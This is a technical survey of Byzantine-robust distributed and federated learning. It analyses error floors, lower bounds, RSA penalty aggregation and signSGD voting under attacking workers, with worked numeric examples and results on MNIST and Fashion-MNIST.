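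A neural network's loss can be high even where its gradient is small, because the loss can have flat regions far above its minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition excludes these regions by requiring the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the excess loss (the current loss minus the minimum), for some positive μ. Under this condition, the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor of at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)). This bound grows as μ shrinks, because a slight error in the gradient can then leave the loss far above its minimum.

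For convex losses under the same condition, they show that G² can be twice the average squared gradient of the honest workers at the best model. The floor then depends on whether the workers still disagree at that model. If one model fits every honest worker's data perfectly, their gradients are all zero there, so G is zero and the floor disappears, even though the workers disagree at other models. This could favour very large models, which can often fit all the training data.

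However, the matching value of B² can be large. It is 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest worker's loss. If L_max/μ is 100, B² is 199, and even a rule with the smallest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), would need more than 201 workers to tolerate a single attacker. The true B may be much smaller, since this formula covers every convex problem with those constants.

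Allouah and colleagues also compared their bound with measured training losses on a least-squares problem small enough for them to compute L and μ exactly. They used 20 honest workers and between 1 and 19 Byzantine ones. The bound was most reliable when there were few attackers. When attackers made up more than a quarter of the workers, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, as in the ten-worker example. The curves of predicted and measured loss still had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale, so the theory predicts how the floor changes with the number of attackers better than it predicts the floor's height.

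### Gradient noise and momentum

So far each honest worker has used all its data in every round. With small random batches, gradient noise adds up to σ² to the expected variance of the honest messages, and the rule's error can grow accordingly. Ruan and colleagues proved the first bounds that cover this noise and both kinds of heterogeneity together. Their floors for the squared gradient are, up to constant factors:

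| What honest workers send | Error floor |
|---|---|
| The latest gradient | κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²) |
| Local momentum | κG²/(1 − κB²) |

Local momentum is a running average of a worker's recent gradients. It removes the noise from the floor but leaves the heterogeneity. It doesn't make the guarantee converge faster, since the vanishing part shrinks as 1/√T either way. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, both floors apply to the excess loss after division by μ, and the vanishing part shrinks as 1/T. (One summary formula in the paper swaps G and B, but the theorems have them as above.)

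When B is zero and the learning rate is small, the floor without momentum is close to κ(G² + σ²), while the detailed theorem for momentum gives 56κG². Taken literally, the guarantee with momentum is better only if σ² is more than 55 times G². But Ruan and colleagues chose their parameters to keep the proof simple and note that other choices would give smaller constants, so the 56 is not evidence that momentum raises the floor when noise is low.

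### What the lower bounds prove

Ruan and colleagues also proved lower bounds that match these floors up to constants. Their construction has only two workers, both honest. In its simplest form, with B = 0, the workers' gradients are μθ + G and μθ − G. These gradients average to μθ, so the best model is θ = 0, and their variance is G².

An aggregation rule can compute the correct average and then subtract √κ · G from it. The squared error is κG², the most that a coefficient of κ allows. Gradient descent with this rule stops where μθ = √κ · G, and the squared honest gradient there is κG². Therefore, no proof that uses only κ and G can guarantee a lower floor.

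In a similar example, noise that averages to zero causes a lasting error. Both workers now have the true gradient μθ, and each adds or subtracts σ according to its own coin flip. If the flips agree, the messages are identical and the rule must return their common value. If they differ, the average is exactly right, but the variance is σ², which allows the rule to subtract √κ · σ, and here it always does. The flips differ half the time, so the rule's output is too low by √κ · σ/2 on average. The model therefore settles where the squared gradient is κσ²/4, even if the learning rate shrinks towards zero.

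Nobody would deploy either rule, because with no attackers the plain average would reach the best model in the first case and, with a shrinking learning rate, in the second. The construction is also easier than the real task, since with f = 0 the rule has to satisfy the robustness inequality for only one set of workers, rather than for every set of n − f workers at once, as it would with real attackers. The lower bounds therefore show that no better guarantee can be proved from κ alone, but they don't show that Krum or a median ever reaches the floor.

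A different argument answers that question when B is zero and the workers use all their data. For Krum, MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and the two medians, adding the same vector to every message adds that vector to the output. Suppose the messages x₁, …, xₙ are worst for one of these rules, and worker i has the loss ½‖θ + xᵢ‖². Its gradient is θ + xᵢ, so the rule's output is θ + F(x₁, …, xₙ), and training settles where this output is zero. The squared norm of the honest gradient there equals the rule's aggregation error on its worst input. That error is the rule's exact coefficient times G², or arbitrarily close to it.

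Each of these rules can therefore reach the floor set by its own exact coefficient on a convex problem with a single minimum. The published coefficients are often several times larger, and nothing shows that any of the rules reaches the floors those coefficients imply. The argument also requires honest data that happen to suit the attackers, as in the four-zeros-and-four-ones case, so it does not give a typical value.

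### Gradient descent with a faulty gradient

The descent calculation never uses the fact that workers caused the error. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* builds on this by treating the server as an ordinary optimiser whose gradients are slightly wrong. Optimisation researchers already had theorems for any procedure that returns a gradient with an error e satisfying

‖e‖² ≤ ζ² + α · ‖g‖²

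A rule with coefficient κ meets this condition with ζ² = κG² and α = κB². The absolute error ζ² sets the floor. The relative error, scaled by α, shrinks with the gradient, but it slows training and can prevent convergence if α is too large. An existing theorem about gradient descent then gives a floor of κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)) for the excess loss, which is within a factor of two of the bound that researchers derived specifically for Byzantine workers.

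Accelerated methods use earlier steps to reach a given accuracy in a number of rounds proportional to √(L/μ) instead of L/μ, which is roughly a tenth as many rounds when L/μ = 100. The 2026 paper proves that a suitable accelerated method keeps the floor at the order of ζ²/μ, although older analyses suggested that acceleration would amplify the errors and multiply the floor by √(L/μ).

The accelerated method is faster but requires a smaller α. Gradient descent needs α below 1, while the accelerated method needs it below about √(μ/L), or 0.1 in this example, ignoring constants. It therefore tolerates fewer attackers or less varied data. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the accelerated methods were faster but less robust than gradient descent, as the theory predicts. Even with 40 honest workers and one attacker, the training loss levelled off above its minimum.

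The same paper considers a server that has a rough substitute for the honest loss, perhaps from one trusted worker. The server can then do more computation between rounds and needs fewer messages, but the error floor is of the same order. The server would waste computation if it solved its subproblem far more accurately than the floor.

In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) found a heterogeneity floor for Muon, a very different optimiser that has performed well in training language models. Muon reshapes each momentum matrix so that the step keeps its directions but discards their relative strengths. This limits how far one bad aggregate can move the model, but doesn't correct its direction. In the ten-worker example, an update that kept only the sign of the median would also head for 0. Muon's floor isn't directly comparable with κG² because the theorem uses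 unsquared distances and a different norm.

### From training loss to test accuracy

All these floors concern the loss on the data that honest workers trained on. Users care about new examples, and the excess loss on those has two parts. On average,

excess loss on new data ≤ (loss on new data − training loss) + (training loss − lowest training loss)

The last bracket is the optimisation error, which the convergence theorems bound. The other is the generalisation error, which measures how much worse the model does on examples it hasn't seen. Robust aggregation can affect both.

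Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, studied the generalisation error by asking how much the model's loss on any example can change if one honest training example changes. An algorithm that is insensitive to single examples can't depend heavily on the accidents of its training set. For losses that curve upwards at a rate of at least μ, they limit this change to

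(2C²/μ) · (√κ + 1/((n − f) · m))

where C is the largest gradient any example can produce and m is the number of examples per worker. (Their κ compares the error with the variance in the most variable direction, a stricter standard than total variance.) More data shrinks only the fraction. With 13 honest workers and 1,000 examples each, the fraction is 0.00008, while √κ is at least 0.67 if 4 of 17 workers are Byzantine. For convex losses without this curvature, the bound also grows with the number of steps, so longer training lowers the bound on one error while raising the bound on the other.

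Byzantine workers can produce this sensitivity because they see every message. In the paper's construction, half the honest workers pull the model one way and half the other. The attackers push it in one direction, but switch to the opposite direction if they see that a certain honest example has changed, so one example out of thousands can determine where the model ends up.

In data poisoning, workers train honestly on false data, so they can't react in this way. That distinction hardly matters for the optimisation error, since the two attackers in the ten-worker example create a floor by doing only what a poisoned worker could do. For generalisation, Boudou and colleagues prove a gap between Byzantine attacks and poisoning when at least a third of the workers are Byzantine and the server averages the n − f most consistent messages. In their constructed problem, the generalisation error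 under Byzantine attack exceeds that under the worst poisoning by a factor of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). With 15 workers, this expression is 2 for five attackers and about 3 for seven. In their simulation of 15 workers, a gap also appeared when fewer than a third were Byzantine, but whether it is more than a constant factor in that range remains open.

These results apply more narrowly than the stability bound suggests. The proof converts sensitivity into generalisation error using a problem with one example per worker, where the generalisation error is only 1/(4(n − f)) of the sensitivity, or 1/52 for 13 honest workers. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which Byzantine attacks reduced test accuracy more than poisoning did. Those experiments fit the theory but can't confirm it, because test accuracy also falls when an attack raises the training loss, and practical poisoning attacks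 may be weaker than the strongest possible ones.

The optimisation error and the generalisation error can move in opposite directions. Workers sometimes add random noise to their messages to protect their users' privacy, which increases the optimisation error under robust aggregation. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) shows that the generalisation error first rises with the noise and then falls. A little noise spreads out the honest messages, which gives attackers more room to act. With enough noise, attackers can no longer detect whether a particular example is in the data, so they don't know when to switch. A higher floor on the training loss therefore need not mean an equally large rise in the loss on new data.

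The floor affects accuracy only indirectly, because accuracy counts only whether the model's top answer is right. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, and a robust rule lowers this to 0.6. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the answer is still correct. If the probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the answer becomes wrong. The same floor can therefore leave accuracy unchanged on a task where the model favors most correct answers by a wide margin, and lower it by several percentage points on a task where many margins are narrow.

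## RSA: capping each worker's influence with a penalty

The rules analysed so far combine gradients. *RSA* (Byzantine-Robust Stochastic Aggregation; Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposes combining models instead, because honest workers can in principle agree on one model even when their gradients differ. Each worker trains its own model, with a penalty for differing from the server's. Allouah and colleagues credit RSA with the first formal treatment of Byzantine learning on heterogeneous data.

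### The penalty and the updates

Let θ₀ be the server's model and θᵢ worker i's. The main version of RSA looks for the models that minimise

Σ_{honest i} [lossᵢ(θᵢ) + λ · ‖θᵢ − θ₀‖₁] + R(θ₀)

The ℓ1 norm, ‖·‖₁, adds up the absolute differences over all parameters, and λ sets the price of disagreement. R is a regulariser, a term that keeps the server's parameters from growing large. In each round, worker i computes a gradient gᵢ at its own model, and then the worker and the server each take a step:

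worker i: θᵢ ← θᵢ − γ · (gᵢ + λ · sign(θᵢ − θ₀))

server: θ₀ ← θ₀ − γ · (∇R(θ₀) + λ · Σ_{all i} sign(θ₀ − θᵢ))

For each parameter, the sign is 1 if the difference is positive and −1 if it is negative. A Byzantine worker can send any model, but the server uses only whether each parameter is above or below its own. One worker can therefore move a parameter by at most γλ per round, whether it sends a million or a number just above the server's. The server doesn't need an estimate f̂ of the number of attackers, and signs take so little computation that RSA ran faster than Krum and the geometric median in the paper's timings.

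### A threshold for λ and a floor that grows with it

Suppose all the models sit at θ*, the best single model for the honest workers' data. Each worker's own data still pull on its model there, because the honest gradients cancel only when added together (along with the regulariser's). The penalty can resist a pull of up to λ on each parameter. If λ is at least

λ₀ = the largest absolute entry of any honest worker's gradient at θ*

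then no worker's model moves away, and Li and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one. Below the threshold, the two solutions can differ even if nobody attacks.

RSA's convergence theorem bounds the total squared distance of the server's and the honest workers' models from θ*. If λ is at least λ₀ and the learning rate shrinks as 1/k, this distance after k rounds is at most a term that vanishes as 1/k plus a constant proportional to λ²f²d, where d is the number of parameters. The f² arises because f attackers can all push a parameter in the same direction, with a combined force of λf. If λ is below λ₀, the bound has an extra term for the distance between the two solutions.

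A large λ thus removes the bias but gives attackers more influence. Li and colleagues recommend a λ somewhat below λ₀, which lowers the error floor but leaves some bias. Heterogeneity still affects the floor, because more varied data raise λ₀ and so require a larger λ to remove the bias. In the gradient rules, heterogeneity entered the floor through κG² instead.

The theorem holds even without an honest majority because the regulariser pulls the server's model back more strongly the further it moves away. Without the regulariser, nine attackers would outweigh eight honest workers and the model would drift forever. With it, the model eventually stops moving, but possibly far from a useful solution, so the theorem doesn't contradict the breakdown point.

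### The ten workers under RSA

In the ten-worker example, five honest workers hold 0, three hold 1, and the ideal model is 0.375. The example leaves out the regulariser and gradient noise, and both attackers always report a number below the server's.

An honest worker's data pulls its model θᵢ with strength a − θᵢ, where a is the worker's number, and the penalty pulls the model towards the server's with strength at most λ. If a is within λ of the server's model θ₀, the worker's model moves to θ₀ and hovers around it. Its signs then point one way more often than the other, so its average push on the server is exactly a − θ₀. If a is further away, the worker's model stops λ short of a and its push is capped at λ. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026) proves the general version of this cap for a smoothed penalty.

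The server's model settles where the pushes add up to zero:

| λ | Push from the three 1s | Push from the five 0s | Push from the two attackers | Server settles at | Without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | −5 × 0.02 = −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5/6 | 3 × 0.833 = 2.5 | −5 × 0.167 = −0.833 | −1.667 | 0.167 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3 × 1.375 = 4.125 | 5 × 0.375 = 1.875 | −6 | −0.375 | 0.375 |

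With λ = 0.1, most of the error is bias. The cap greatly weakens the upward pull of the three workers holding 1, so the model would reach only 0.06 even with no attackers. As λ shrinks towards zero, the result approaches 0, the same result the median gave. With λ = 3, the cap doesn't limit any honest worker and there is no bias, but each attacker pushes with a force of 3, more than twice that of any honest worker.

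Between these extremes, the model settles at λ/5 for λ up to 5/6 and at 0.375 − λ/4 beyond that, so λ = 5/6 gives the best result. The honest loss is then 0.022 above its minimum, compared with 0.070 for the median. Beyond 5/6, the distance from the ideal is 2λ/8, which is the attackers' combined force divided by the number of honest workers. The square of this distance grows as λ²f², as in the theorem.

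The best λ here is above the threshold, contrary to the paper's advice. At the ideal model, 0.375, the largest honest gradient is 0.625, so the threshold λ₀ is 0.625. Setting λ to that value would leave the model at 0.125. The threshold depends on honest gradients only at the ideal model. Once the attackers have pulled the model down, the workers holding 1 are further from it and need a higher cap to counteract the attack.

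The advice works better when one unusual worker determines the threshold. If seven honest workers held 0 and one held 8, the ideal would be 1 and λ₀ would be 7. Under the same attack, λ = 7 brings the model to −1, while λ = 1 brings it to −0.14. In both examples, choosing λ well requires the honest data and the number of attackers, and the server knows neither.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested RSA on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They used softmax regression, a linear classifier that scores each digit by weighting the pixels. They ran tests with 20 workers, of which 0, 4 or 8 were Byzantine, and used plain averaging with no attackers as the benchmark.

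When every worker held a random share of the images, RSA came close to the benchmark without attackers and under most of the attacks. The geometric median did about as well. Krum and the coordinate-wise median were usually worse, even without attackers.

These attacks were crude. In one, the Byzantine workers sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 10,000. In another, they multiplied their true message by −4. In a third, they sent 100 for every parameter, and even unprotected averaging still worked, because adding the same amount to every weight raises all ten digits' scores equally and doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

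The RSA paper reports tests of different values of λ under this third attack, with 8 Byzantine workers. Accuracy fell when λ was too large, and also when it was too small, because workers then relied on their own data and shared little. This fits the theory, but under an attack that harms the classifier, a large λ would probably reduce accuracy more.

In the harder test, each pair of workers had the images of a single digit, and all the Byzantine workers copied one honest worker. With 4 Byzantine workers, the images of two digits were missing, so the best possible accuracy was about 80%. Krum failed, and RSA beat both medians. With 8, the best possible accuracy was about 60%, and RSA came close to it while Krum and both medians failed.

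The ten-worker example suggests why. If the two attackers copy a worker holding 0 and λ is at least 0.7, RSA's model settles at 0.3, because seven workers each push down by 0.3 and three each push up by 0.7. This is the plain average of the ten numbers, so the minority still affects the result, whereas it has no effect on the median. The test therefore favours RSA. Attackers who always pushed down with full force would bring the model to 0.14 at λ = 0.7.

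The RSA paper also sets λ separately for different tests, from 0.01 under one attack with 8 Byzantine workers to 0.5 for the one-digit data. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose λ to suit it.

Dong fixed the settings before running the main attack. There were ten honest workers, each with an uneven mix of classes, and two Byzantine workers. The Byzantine workers used the Min-Max attack, which shifts the average of the honest messages backwards as far as it can without standing out. The resulting false message may be no further from any honest message than the two most distant honest messages are from each other. This version of RSA caps the length of a worker's whole push instead of its push on each parameter. Fashion-MNIST replaces MNIST's digits with pictures of clothing. Accuracies are averages over 20 runs.

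| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Min-Max | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 88.5% | 85.8% | 78.2% | 73.7% |
| Geometric median | 88.9% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 89.4% | 81.1% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 81.3% | 65.7% | 72.4% | 63.6% |
| Krum | 80.4% | 65.9% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

RSA still does well, but it beats the geometric median by less than one point on MNIST and does worse than it on clothing. The attack's strength also varies between rules, because it acts on whatever messages each rule combines.

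### What the cap leaves open

Dong also measured the bias that comes from setting λ below the threshold. With uneven data, the threshold was 1.0 to 1.7 on MNIST and 2.1 to 4.5 on Fashion-MNIST. With λ = 0.5, the solution of the penalised problem was 0.34 to 0.62 away from the ideal model on MNIST and 0.53 to 0.95 on Fashion-MNIST. When the workers' data were nearly alike, the distance was at most 0.05. The server can't compute the threshold in practice, because it depends on the honest workers' full data.

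Another of Dong's experiments removed the cap from a compressed relative of RSA, in which the server stores a running estimate of each worker's push. Under an attack with very large messages, removing the cap reduced accuracy on MNIST from 87% to 3%. It made no difference under Min-Max, because those attackers stay below the cap.

RSA magnifies small differences, since a number barely below the server's counts as much as one far below it. Lin, Li and Ling (2021), in *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, illustrate this with two honest workers, one attacker and an ideal model of 0.5. The attacker's messages come ever closer to the server's model but always stay below it. With λ = 0.5, the server's model settles at 0.25. In their alternative method, workers send the push itself, a number between −λ and λ, so a tiny message has a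 tiny effect. This method ended up closer to the ideal under the same attack, but an attacker who knows the method can send −λ every round and bring the model back to 0.25. The theoretical floor is still of order λ²f².

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that RSA can't stop attacks made of small, consistent shifts because it doesn't use workers' past behaviour. Like Allouah and colleagues, they also object that RSA's theory assumes strong convexity, meaning the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Regularised softmax regression satisfies this assumption, but neural networks generally don't.

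*Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (Zhu and Ling, 2022) extends the theory to many non-convex losses. In this variant, workers send only signs and randomly alter some of them to protect privacy. The floor is again of order λ²f², but altering the signs adds a term that remains even with no attackers. The theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point where the penalised objective is nearly flat, and the honest loss may not be nearly flat there.

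Their experiments went beyond linear models to include a small neural network on MNIST and a network with about 368,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A tenth of the workers were Byzantine and copied an honest worker, and the data were partly uneven across workers. The private variant still learned a usable model on both datasets, and plain RSA performed similarly on MNIST. The geometric median almost failed on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10.

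*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2020) removes the server. Each machine compares its model with its neighbours' models, and each neighbour can shift that machine's model by at most λ per parameter. The remaining error then depends on the shape of the network as well as the number of Byzantine machines.

A simpler relative of RSA, signSGD with majority vote, uses the signs of gradients instead of model differences. For each parameter, the workers vote up or down and the server takes a fixed step in the winning direction. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, prove that the worst attack is to always vote against the true gradient. If an honest worker votes correctly with probability p, the correct direction wins on average as long as the Byzantine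 share of workers is below 1 − 1/(2p). This limit falls from 44% at p = 0.9 to 17% at p = 0.6, and p approaches one half near the optimum, where noise outweighs the gradient.

Their analysis assumes that all honest workers estimate the same gradient. When workers hold different data, the vote discards information that RSA keeps. In the ten-worker example, a worker that holds the value 0 always votes to move the model down while the model is above 0. Under RSA with λ = 0.1, the same worker's signs point down about 60% of the time once the model settles at 0.02, so the server can infer how weakly that worker's data pulls the model down.

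## Impossibility results: the error no algorithm can avoid

RSA and the gradient rules leave different error floors, so part of the lost accuracy depends on the method. Another part is lost under every method because the server lacks the information needed to recover it.

Both parts appear in the ten-worker example. Depending on which two of the seven zeros and three ones are false, the honest average is 0.375, 0.25 or 0.125. Training the model to 0.25 keeps it within 0.125 of the honest optimum, which limits the excess loss to 0.0078. Any other choice has a larger worst case, so no rule can guarantee an excess loss below 0.0078 on these messages. Under the quiet attack, the median's excess loss was 0.070, nine times as much, and a better rule could avoid most of it. A trimmed mean set for two attackers would settle at 1/6, with an excess loss of 0.022.

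### Two worlds with the same messages

The general argument uses n − f workers with the loss ½θ² and f workers with the loss ½(θ − a)². The server may know both functions and f exactly, but it does not know which workers are honest.

In the attack world, the f unusual workers are Byzantine. Every honest worker has the loss ½θ², and the best model is 0.

In the rare-data world, the f unusual workers are honest, and f of the others are Byzantine. That leaves n − 2f ordinary honest workers, so the best model is p = a · f/(n − f).

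A model θ has an excess loss of ½θ² in the attack world and ½(θ − p)² in the rare-data world. Whatever θ the server chooses, it is at least p/2 from one of the two optima, so its excess loss in that world is at least p²/8. The honest gradients are identical in the attack world, and in the rare-data world their variance is G² = a² · f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Substituting this into p²/8 gives

excess loss ≥ f · G² / (8(n − 2f))

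With 17 workers, 4 attackers and a = 1, the two optima are 0 and 0.31, and G² is 0.213. The excess loss is then at least 0.012 in one of the worlds. The factor f/(n − 2f) also appears in the single-step bound, which uses the same pattern of messages.

More rounds of training don't help, because in both worlds the Byzantine workers follow the protocol with a false loss function. The server can ask for gradients at new models, second derivatives or a full copy of the data, and every worker will give the same answer in both worlds. A better filter also fails, since it must remove the same workers in both. If it removes the f unusual workers, it stops an attack in one world and discards real data in the other. Randomizing the algorithm doesn't help either, because the expected excess losses in the two worlds still add up to at least p²/4. The Byzantine workers don't need to know other workers'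 messages, so the bound also applies when they can only train on false data.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe the same dilemma in the bucketing paper. They prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which the squared gradient is at least of order (f/n)G² and the excess loss is at least of order (f/n)G²/μ. This holds even if the honest losses are smooth and strongly convex. The lower bounds of Ruan and colleagues are narrower, because they limit only what proofs based on κ can guarantee.

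The bucketing paper also gives an upper bound of the same order, but the order leaves out constant factors, which can be large. One of the rules the paper covers is centered clipping, which shortens messages that lie far from the previous round's result before averaging them. In their earlier analysis of that rule, Karimireddy and colleagues obtained a constant of 4,000, which they had not tried to reduce.

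The gap is small for the trimmed mean. Its exact coefficient is f/(n − 2f), which gives a floor of fG²/(2(n − 2f)) for losses with μ = 1, four times the unavoidable minimum. The factor of four arises because any rule with a finite κ must be exact when all honest workers agree. Such a rule takes the model to 0 in both worlds, which is a distance p from the rare-data optimum. Aiming for p/2 would halve the worst-case distance, but the server would then err even when the honest workers agree perfectly.

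These bounds describe the worst problem with a given G, so a particular dataset may allow a smaller error. To avoid the bounds altogether, the server needs information that distinguishes the two worlds. Trusted data would provide this, and so would redundancy, where several workers hold the same examples and the server can compare their answers. In the coded scheme of Li and colleagues, the error floor disappears once every worker holds all the data.

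### Limiting how unusual an honest worker can be

G² limits only the average squared deviation of the honest gradients. A few honest gradients may therefore lie far from the rest, and attackers can imitate them. *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that every honest gradient lies within a distance ζ of the honest average.

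This changes how the bound depends on f. In the rare-data world, the unusual workers' gradients are a(n − 2f)/(n − f) from the honest average. Setting ζ to this distance gives p = ζ · f/(n − 2f), so the squared gradient is at least

¼ · (f/(n − 2f))² · ζ²

in one of the worlds. Murata and colleagues proved a lower bound of order (f/n)²ζ² for every algorithm under their assumption. It doesn't contradict the earlier bound of order (f/n)G². In the example, ζ² is (n − 2f)/f times G², so both formulas describe the same error.

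They also found a method that attains this order. The server accepts a worker's momentum only if at least half of all the messages lie within a chosen radius of it, and then averages the accepted ones. With a large enough radius, every honest message is accepted. A false message is accepted only if it is close to an honest one, which puts it within two radii of the honest average. At most f false messages are accepted, so they move the result by at most f/n times two radii. The method doesn't require f as an input, but the right radius depends on ζ and the gradient noise, which the operator has to estimate.

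Ignoring constants, the new floor is lower than (f/n)G² when f/n is below G²/ζ². Murata and colleagues measured ζ/G ratios of roughly 1 to 3 for several neural networks on image data and one realistic federated dataset. At a ratio of 3, the guarantee improves only if fewer than one worker in nine is Byzantine. One honest worker with very unusual data can make the ratio much larger.

### A breakdown point below one half

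So far the honest losses have all had the same curvature, and the attackers needed half the workers to make every guarantee impossible. If the curvatures differ, fewer attackers are enough.

Suppose nine of 17 workers hold data that every model fits equally well, so their gradients are always zero. Four others have the loss ½(θ − z)², and the last four have ½θ². One of these two groups of four is Byzantine, and the server can't tell which. The best model is therefore either z or 0. Since z can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on its error, even though fewer than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine. Something similar could happen when phones train a model with a parameter that matters only for a rare word. Most phones never see the word and send a zero for that parameter, so the attackers only need to match the number of honest phones that do see it.

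The bound G² + B²‖g‖² on the honest variance shows when this can occur. Let the four honest workers with an opinion send u and the nine others 0. The average is 4u/13 and the variance is 36u²/169, which is 9/4 times the squared average. In general the ratio is (n − 2f)/f, so the example is possible whenever B² is at least that large, or equivalently when

f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²)

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues proved that this fraction is a breakdown point for every algorithm, and that below it

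excess loss ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f · G² / (n − (2 + B²)f)

Their proof assumes a smooth, strongly convex honest loss. It gives the nine workers slightly curved losses instead of flat ones and moves the two candidate optima as far apart as G and B permit. The results for 17 workers are as follows.

| B² | Breakdown fraction | Most attackers below it | Factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
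| 0 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.25 | 0.235 | 3 | No guarantee possible |

With four attackers and the same G, the unavoidable error is therefore nine times as large at B² = 2 as at B² = 0.

Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with the smallest possible coefficient κ, so they concluded that robust gradient descent can match the error bound in order of magnitude, but only up to a lower breakdown point. The trimmed mean's exact coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), removes this limitation. Their convergence theorem requires κB² < 1, which for this κ is equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The trimmed mean therefore works for any f/n below the breakdown point, with an error floor four times the lower bound.

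A larger model can remove the error floor by fitting all the honest data perfectly, since G can then be zero, but it doesn't remove the breakdown point. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in the bucketing paper that training then converges with no remaining error if B² is below n/(60cf), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. For the trimmed mean with full gradients, the theorem of Allouah and colleagues requires only B² < 2.25 when 4 of 17 workers are Byzantine. That limit can't be raised, because the example of four against four has G = 0 and B² = 2.25.

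### Least squares and the tests of the breakdown point

Least squares needs B because honest workers' losses usually have different curvatures. A worker with one example (x, y) has the gradient x(xθ − y), which increases by x² when θ increases by 1. For the bound to hold at very large θ, B² must be at least the variance of x² across workers divided by the square of the mean of x². If there are many workers and x is normally distributed with mean zero, this ratio is 2, and no guarantee based on G and B alone can hold when a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

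The same data can satisfy many pairs of G and B, because a larger B allows a smaller G. On MNIST, Allouah and colleagues estimated both at 101 points along a line from the trained model to one with every parameter set to 10,000, then chose the pair with the smallest error bound. Setting B to zero gave a vastly larger bound, because G then had to account for the disagreement at the far end of the line, which training does not reach.

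Allouah and colleagues ran a least-squares test with seven honest workers, each holding a single data point, and three Byzantine workers. The server used nearest neighbor mixing, which averages each message with its closest neighbours, and then took the trimmed mean. The attackers tried four strategies, such as reversing their gradients or copying an honest worker. Over 40,000 steps, training converged despite the attacks, though more slowly than without attackers. Theory that assumes B = 0 can't account for this convergence. But with three attackers among ten workers, even the best possible rule needs B² below 4/3, and they give no value of B for these data, so the test is consistent with the new theory but doesn't confirm that its guarantee applies.

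They also tested for the breakdown point itself. Ten honest workers each held the images of a single MNIST digit, and between one and nine attackers sent reversed gradients. The server trained a linear classifier with nearest neighbor mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum or one of the medians. All four combinations failed with four or more attackers, which is when more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of a quarter corresponds to B² = 2, so the theory can explain the result. Still, four rules failing under one attack doesn't prove that every algorithm would have failed. RSA tolerated 8 Byzantine workers out of 20 in its own one-digit test, although those attackers only copied an honest worker.

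### Noise, when the server ignores who sent what

Attackers can keep the error from falling below a certain level even if all workers draw data from the same distribution. *Learning from History*, by Karimireddy and colleagues, proves this for every algorithm whose result stays the same if the workers' names are shuffled in each round. For any such algorithm, there is a strongly convex problem on which the excess loss stays at order (f/n)σ²/μ or above, no matter how long training runs. The class includes Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians when workers send their latest gradients.

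Another pair of worlds explains why. Each worker draws one example x per round and has the loss ½(θ − x)². In the rare-example world there are no attackers, and a share q of all examples has x = a while the rest have x = 0. A worker sends the gradient θ − a with probability q and θ otherwise, and the best model is qa. In the attack world, every example has x = 0 and the best model is 0. In each round the attackers randomly choose how many of them send θ − a, using the same distribution as the number of rare examples drawn per round in the rare-example world.

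If the server ignores who sent each message, it can't distinguish these two worlds, so its model is at least qa/2 from one of the two optima. The noise variance in the rare-example world is σ² = a²q(1 − q), so the excess loss is at least qσ²/(8(1 − q)) in one of the two worlds. There must be enough attackers to match the random number of rare examples in every round, so q must be somewhat smaller than f/n.

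The theorem similarly requires f to be at least 4(1 + log t) for t rounds. With natural logarithms, that is at least 32 attackers for 1,000 rounds and 60 for a million. The theorem doesn't cover a system with 4 attackers after the first round, though an error floor may exist there too.

A server that tracks which worker sent what can tell the worlds apart, because every worker occasionally sends θ − a in the rare-example world, but only the same few workers ever do in the attack world. Local momentum uses this difference. A running average of the server's own past aggregates doesn't help, because it still doesn't take into account who sent what. If the attackers could take over different workers in every round, the bound would apply to all algorithms.

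### Too few examples per worker

Larger batches also lower the noise floor, but a worker with m examples can't use a batch larger than m. Averaging over rounds only brings the worker's gradient closer to the gradient on its own fixed dataset, which still differs slightly from other workers' gradients even when all the datasets are drawn from the same distribution.

Yin and colleagues asked how close a server can come to the best model for the whole population, as opposed to the best model for the honest workers' training data. Their lower bound comes from the problem of estimating the mean of a bell curve in d dimensions. With constant probability, the distance between any algorithm's estimate and the true mean is at least of order

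(f/n)/√m + √(d/(nm))

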